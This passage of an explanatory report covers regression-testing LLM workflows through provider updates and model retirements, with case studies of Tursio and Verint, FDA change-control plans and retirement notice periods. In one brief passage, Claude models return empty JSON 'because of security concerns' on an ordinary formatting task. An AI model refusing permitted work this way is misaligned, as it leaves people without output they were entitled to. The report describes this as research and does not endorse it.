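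The other model they compared, `chatgpt-4o-latest`, behaved about the same on both dates, so a difference in how the two teams ran the test is unlikely to explain the reversal. A company's August tests of the changed model would have been misleading by October. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ so much the next day. That goes too far, because OpenAI never presented the changed model's name as referring to a fixed version, and the change was for the better.

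They also found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from `chatgpt-4o-latest` through the API as from GPT-4o in ChatGPT, even though OpenAI offers `chatgpt-4o-latest` to developers as the ChatGPT version. An alarm on the API is therefore weak evidence of what the supplier company's staff see in the app.

### The smallest change a test can detect

Noise in a behaviour check limits how small a change it can detect. Kaplan measured this noise by running each model twice on the same questions, and the two rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

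From the noise, Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. With 35 harmful requests in one wording each, it was 11 to 23 points.

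The supplier company's comparison on 1,000 emails had a standard error of 1.18 points, so the minimum detectable change is 3.3 points. A daily check on 50 emails with the same churn would have a minimum of about 15 points. It could detect a complete failure to read German numbers, but not a slight rise in errors on credits. More emails would lower the minimum, but a better judge might help very little, because scoring accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons.

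Kaplan reports how large a change could still be hidden when a comparison shows none. With reasoning on, the copy with three-quarters harmful training was within 3 points of the other copy. Kaplan tested small models changed by deliberate training, so these figures may not apply to provider updates. Readings of the same unmodified model on different rented servers also differed by up to 3 points, which a monitor could mistake for an update.

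### After an alarm

An alarm from any of these tests is a good reason to rerun the regression suite. The company can't run the old version alongside the new one, so it has to compare the new results with stored ones. It should run the suite several times while the model is behaving well, to measure how much the results normally vary, and keep every output with its date, settings and model name.

The alarm doesn't show that anything got worse. On one endpoint that Chauvin and colleagues monitored with the letter "x", the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turns tokens into text. If the suite's results match the stored ones to within the noise, the company can record the date and carry on.

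The alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because new weights, different chips and a revised system prompt can all shift the same probabilities. Asking the provider may not reveal the cause either. When Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of these, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

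The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. A one-letter prompt can't reveal a fault that affects only long threads or attachments. It can also miss a fault that affects few requests. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic did at first in August 2025, there is an 82% chance that none of a day's 24 monitoring requests will be misrouted. The company should therefore run part of its regression suite on a schedule even when no alarm has gone off, starting with the emails that announce new bank details.

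## Deciding whether to adopt an update

After testing a new model, the supplier company has a list of differences between the old records and the new ones, and somebody has to decide whether to switch. Suppose the new model holds every invoice sent from a free webmail address, while the old model paid them. The tests count each of these holds as a failure because the stored decision is "pay", but the finance manager might welcome the extra caution. The clerk would have more emails to read, and a one-person supplier who has always used such an address would wait longer to be paid.

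### Intended changes and regressions

A difference is a regression only if it removes behaviour that somebody still wants, and the test results don't show whether anybody does. In a trial by Chishti and colleagues, one prompt asked for JSON but left out some of the data. Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. The researchers list this as a format regression, but a company that worries about invented values might consider it an improvement.

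A change that the provider made on purpose can still be a regression for a particular workflow, so the provider's intentions aren't enough to decide whether to adopt an update. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes such a regression in Tursio, a search program that turns questions typed in English into database queries. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4.1 follow instructions more closely than GPT-4 and infer less about what the prompt left unstated. When a Tursio user asked about the "last three months", GPT-4.1 left out the sorting by date that the query needed.

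The people who rely on each behaviour therefore have to say which differences they want, and they should do so before they see the results. Afterwards, they may be tempted to call whatever the new model does an improvement, especially when the old one is about to be retired. One decision about webmail addresses covers all the invoices that changed for that reason, so they don't have to judge every email. The company can then correct the stored records or add an instruction to the prompt.

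### Separating the model from the prompt

The company's prompt contains a year of small corrections for the old model's habits. Testing the new model with that prompt may make it look worse than it is. But if the developers rewrite the prompt first, they change two things at once and can't tell which one affected the results. They can separate the two by testing several combinations on the same emails. The figures here are made up:

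| Model | Prompt | Records fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 96% |
| New | Old | 93% |
| New | New | 97% |

Changing only the model lowers accuracy by 3 points, and rewriting the prompt for the new model then raises it by 4. The whole migration therefore gains 1 point, which is the figure that matters for the decision because it compares what suppliers get now with what they would get afterwards.

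The 1-point gain doesn't show that the new model is better, because the developers' changes to the prompt might have helped the old model just as much. To find out, they can run the old model with the new prompt. If that combination gets 98% right, the company would do better to use the new prompt with the old model for as long as that model is available.

Unequal effort can also bias the comparison. If the developers spent a year on the old prompt and an afternoon on the new one, the new model can probably score above 97%. But the new prompt may suit the test emails unusually well, so the final comparison needs a fresh set of emails.

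### Two companies that changed models

Tursio's developers built their program on GPT-4-32k in 2023. Each user's question triggers 33 model calls on average. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would retire GPT-4-32k, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI retired that model with three months' notice, so Tursio moved again, to GPT-4.1.

With the old prompts, Tursio passed all of its regression tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Tursio handles thousands of questions a day, and a 2% failure rate in live use would mean 20 failures per thousand. The new models' errors included inventing column names and misreading a column called TIMES_LATE as a date. The developers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and worked examples, and some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, Tursio passed every test on GPT-4.1.

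The recovery to 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers revise prompts until every test passes. Tripathi and colleagues don't report how the new prompts performed with the old model or on questions not used for tuning. Their results still show that the old prompts caused most or all of the 2-point drop, since GPT-4.1 could do the tasks when the prompts spelled them out.

For later migrations, the company collected 110 questions from real use and sorted them into easy, moderate and hard. Developers run these on the new model, revise the prompts behind any failures using the provider's prompting guide, and repeat until all the questions pass. They then run the ordinary regression tests and add new questions to the collection if any test fails. The first migration took a couple of months. With this procedure, the time fell to a couple of weeks, though some of the saving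 may be due to experience.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the customer-service company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a program that answers questions from source documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Verint has to replace the models in its products roughly every 12 months.

The company began with eleven models that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. It dropped those that couldn't follow the required output format, then compared the rest with the old model on correct answers, frequency of "I don't know" responses, and speed. It checked the remaining models for unwanted phrases such as "according to", and finally chose a set that covered every region. For five of the models, the table gives the estimated change in correct answers relative to Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points with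 90% intervals.

| Model | Verint's own questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Dearer, and missing from three regions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as the main model |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for work with files |
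| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Not clearly better than the old model |

Verint's rule was stricter than a migration requires. Verint dropped Gemma because the intervals did not rule out a loss, but a company willing to accept a loss of up to 5 points could have kept it.

The estimates also depend on a model judge. Three people graded a sample of answers to measure how often the judge was wrong. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the same error rates for every model, an assumption that has reversed the result of a comparison elsewhere. On Verint's own questions, the judge marked about 37% of the wrong answers as correct. The calculation starts by assuming that each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. This pulls the models' scores together, so the real gaps may be larger.

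Unlike Tursio, Verint gained little from rewriting its prompt. Its researchers tried five new prompts on Nova 2 Lite, some written by hand and some by optimisation software, and none was clearly better on both HotpotQA and Verint's own questions. One from Amazon's optimiser lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 3.3 points. With two others, the model answered more of Verint's questions correctly, but the share of "I don't know" replies rose from 2.1% to around 7%, and neither prompt helped on HotpotQA.

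But a small change to the prompt decided the outcome for Qwen3-32B. The model often broke the output format with the old prompt, and the team fixed this by adding examples of correct output. They eventually chose Qwen3-32B, but would have rejected it if they had judged every model only on the old prompt.

The two companies' results probably differ because their tasks differ. Tursio's program needs exact column names and unstated sorting rules, while a Verint customer can accept many wordings of an answer. The supplier records are more like Tursio's queries, so the company should expect to revise its prompt.

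### Thresholds that block an update

Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding whether to adopt an update. The customer writes a contract with measurable thresholds, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and runs each test several times. It then compares each group's results with that group's threshold. If any group falls short, the update stops until someone has reviewed it and changed the prompt, changed the workflow or switched to a fallback.

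In one example, an assistant that writes programs has to meet several separate requirements. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, including all mandatory ones, its JSON must always be correctly formatted, and a security audit must find no violations. Excellent database code therefore can't make up for a security hole, as it could if the results were averaged.

One test ran 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output three to five times each on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Code for databases and authentication was stable across models, but the output of JSON tasks varied. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data that a program might not expect.

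The trial shows that grouping tests helps to locate a problem, but not that the thresholds lead to good decisions. The researchers set the thresholds by intuition, did the work by hand, and describe the study as exploratory. Even five clean runs of one prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, so the trial couldn't have established that any model was free of security violations.

The supplier company already has thresholds in its contract. It still has to decide which of them should block an update, as in this invented result:

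| Clause | Threshold | New model | If the model misses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: hold when asked or when bank details change | No "pay" in 2,000 runs | 0 | Block |
| R2: correct amount | At least 99.5% | 99.7% | Block |
| R3: hold when information is missing | At least 99% | 99.3% | Block |
| R4: pay ordinary invoices | At most 5% held | 8% held | Clerk and finance manager decide |

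The new model fails only R4. With 180 ordinary invoices a day, it would hold about five more than the contract allows, and these would take the clerk around 16 minutes to deal with. She and the finance manager might reasonably accept that for fewer wrong amounts. They should record the exception and a date to review it, or people will soon stop applying the 5% limit.

Chance also affects whether a model passes. If a model's true accuracy on amounts is exactly 99.5%, it will make six or more errors in 1,000 records, and so miss R2, about 38% of the time. If its true accuracy is 99.0%, it will pass about 7% of the time. A company that needs 99.5% in live use should therefore test more records or require a higher score. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to set thresholds under this kind of uncertainty.

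### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators have faced the same decision where errors can injure people. In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device usually needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For devices that use AI, the company can instead get certain future changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives the details.

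A plan lists the specific changes the company intends to make. It sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users, and it fixes the acceptance criteria in advance. It also assesses the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of the changes combined. If a change fails its criteria and the company can't resolve the failure, the company must record the failure and leave the change out.

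In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a maker wants to retrain software that sounds an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of real cases that set off the alarm) must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The plan therefore has one criterion for the intended change and another for the behaviour that must be preserved. In another version of the example, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The plan didn't include this apparent improvement, so the maker needs a new authorisation before it can offer the device for that purpose.

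The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. The supplier company could do the same with little extra work. If it compared each update only with the previous version and accepted a loss of up to 2 points, five updates that each lost 1 point would all pass, leaving it with a model 5 points worse than the original.

The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from a plan the agency has authorised may break the law. The approach also relies on the device's maker controlling its model. A device built on a hosted language model would probably be a poor fit, because its maker couldn't list the changes the provider will make next year.

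### Running both models, then switching gradually

Stored tests can't cover everything suppliers send, so the company should also try the new model on live emails. OpenAI's migration advice is to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. The company could use shadow testing, sending every email to both models for two weeks while the payments program acts only on the old model's records. Ten working days would give 2,000 emails. If the models differ as often as in the earlier example, the clerk would have at least 280 pairs of records to read, or 14 hours' work. She could begin with the pairs where one record has "pay" and the other "hold".

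Shadow testing doesn't reveal how people will react to the new model, because nobody receives its output. It is also unsuitable for an agent that sends emails, unless the company turns off sending.

The next step is a staged release, in which the new model handles a small share of real work that gradually increases. The company should divide the work by supplier, so that each conversation stays with one model. Starting with 5% of emails, or ten a day, limits the damage but is a slow way to find rare faults. About one of those ten emails should be held. If the new model wrongly makes a payment in 1% of such cases, the company would wait an average of 100 working days for the first wrong payment, so it still needs the separate test for R1.

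The company should also decide beforehand what would make it return to the old model. A single "pay" that breaks R1 might be enough, while a few extra holds would not. Going back means restoring everything that changed, not only the model's name. Suppose the old model gave due dates a day early, and the developers added a day to correct them. If they removed that correction when they switched and didn't restore it when they went back, the company would pay every invoice a day early.

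A rollback can't recover money the company has already paid out. But with 30-day terms, most invoices the new model processed in the last few weeks are still unpaid. If the company has stored which model produced each record, it can rerun those emails through the old model and correct the records before the due dates.

Sometimes the company can use both models. In the earlier example where all 60 newly wrong records were German invoices, sending German invoices to the old model and everything else to the new one would raise accuracy from 82% to 88%. Developers would have to maintain two prompts, and the arrangement would end when the provider retired the old model.

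### What happens when a model retires

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined how software projects deal with these deadlines. Kim searched public GitHub code for commits (recorded changes to code) that moved a project away from a model or interface that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Of 22,555 commits, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 of those concerned models that had already shut down. Two people checked a sample of 300 and agreed that only 62% were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the results to allow for the false matches.

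An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date. Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones. Among 85 projects that had been through more than one model retirement, 73% were late the first time and the same share were late on later occasions.

This doesn't mean that 82% of the applications broke, since some projects may have stopped using the model earlier or had no users. Of the genuine migrations after shutdown, the checkers classed 40% as repairs to working systems, 45% as planned changes that didn't mention a fault and 14% as tidying up lists of models. The study probably found late repairs more easily than early, uneventful upgrades, because its search terms included words such as "deprecated" and the error message that a retired model returns.

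Most migrations were small, with a median of 14 lines added and six deleted, although projects with fine-tuned models typically added nearly 700. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Developers can test a model without mentioning it, and 11% of the commits added a line of code for a check or an evaluation. Still, the figures suggest that many projects switched models without measuring what else had changed.

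A retired model normally returns an error, which should be easier to notice than a subtle regression. But in 14 of 180 real migrations (8%), the application's own code hid the error, so the failure was silent. One program for identifying dogs answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the supplier company's program responded to any error by writing "hold", no money would be sent by mistake, but the clerk would find 200 emails waiting. A default of "pay" would be much worse because the program could send money by mistake.

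### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models, while previews may get as little as two weeks. It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would be retired on 14 January 2027, only three months later, and its notice gives no reason. A user on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that this was "without required notice". OpenAI also scheduled its Evals service to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their regression tests there had to move those too.

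Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic told customers on 23 November 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. For models it isn't yet retiring, the company publishes an earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release. Google also publishes an earliest possible date for its stable models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews, as Kim reports. Microsoft, which resells other companies' models, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch and promises a period of overlap with the replacement.

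Kim argues that providers should give longer notice of retirements. When the notice period was about 2.7 times as long, the odds of a late migration were roughly three quarters lower. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only about 13% of migrations were late. Kim adds that only 8% of projects moved to another provider after a retirement, so providers would lose few customers by giving longer notice.

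The evidence for an effect is weaker than that estimate suggests. Moving off the Assistants API required developers to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead. Among the other retirements, 79–98% of migrations were late when the notice was two to four months, and 59–97% were late when it was about six to eight months. Anthropic gave all the shorter notices and OpenAI gave all the longer ones, so differences between their customers could explain some of the gap. The retirement date may also need to be firm. Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and the weekly number of migrations barely changed around either date.

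Longer notice has drawbacks that don't show up in the number of customers who leave. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. Customers may also keep using models with weaknesses that later versions have fixed. Kim suggests the less burdensome measure of putting a warning in the model's responses, so that it reaches the running program instead of somebody's inbox. OpenAI has partly done this by adding a shutdown date to the list of models that a program can request. It may also sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

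Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is very little time for a company that tests properly. If the supplier company spends two weeks revising its prompt, two weeks running both models and four weeks on a staged release, it will have four days left in which it could return to the old model. It would have more time if it tested each promising new model at release instead of waiting for the notice.
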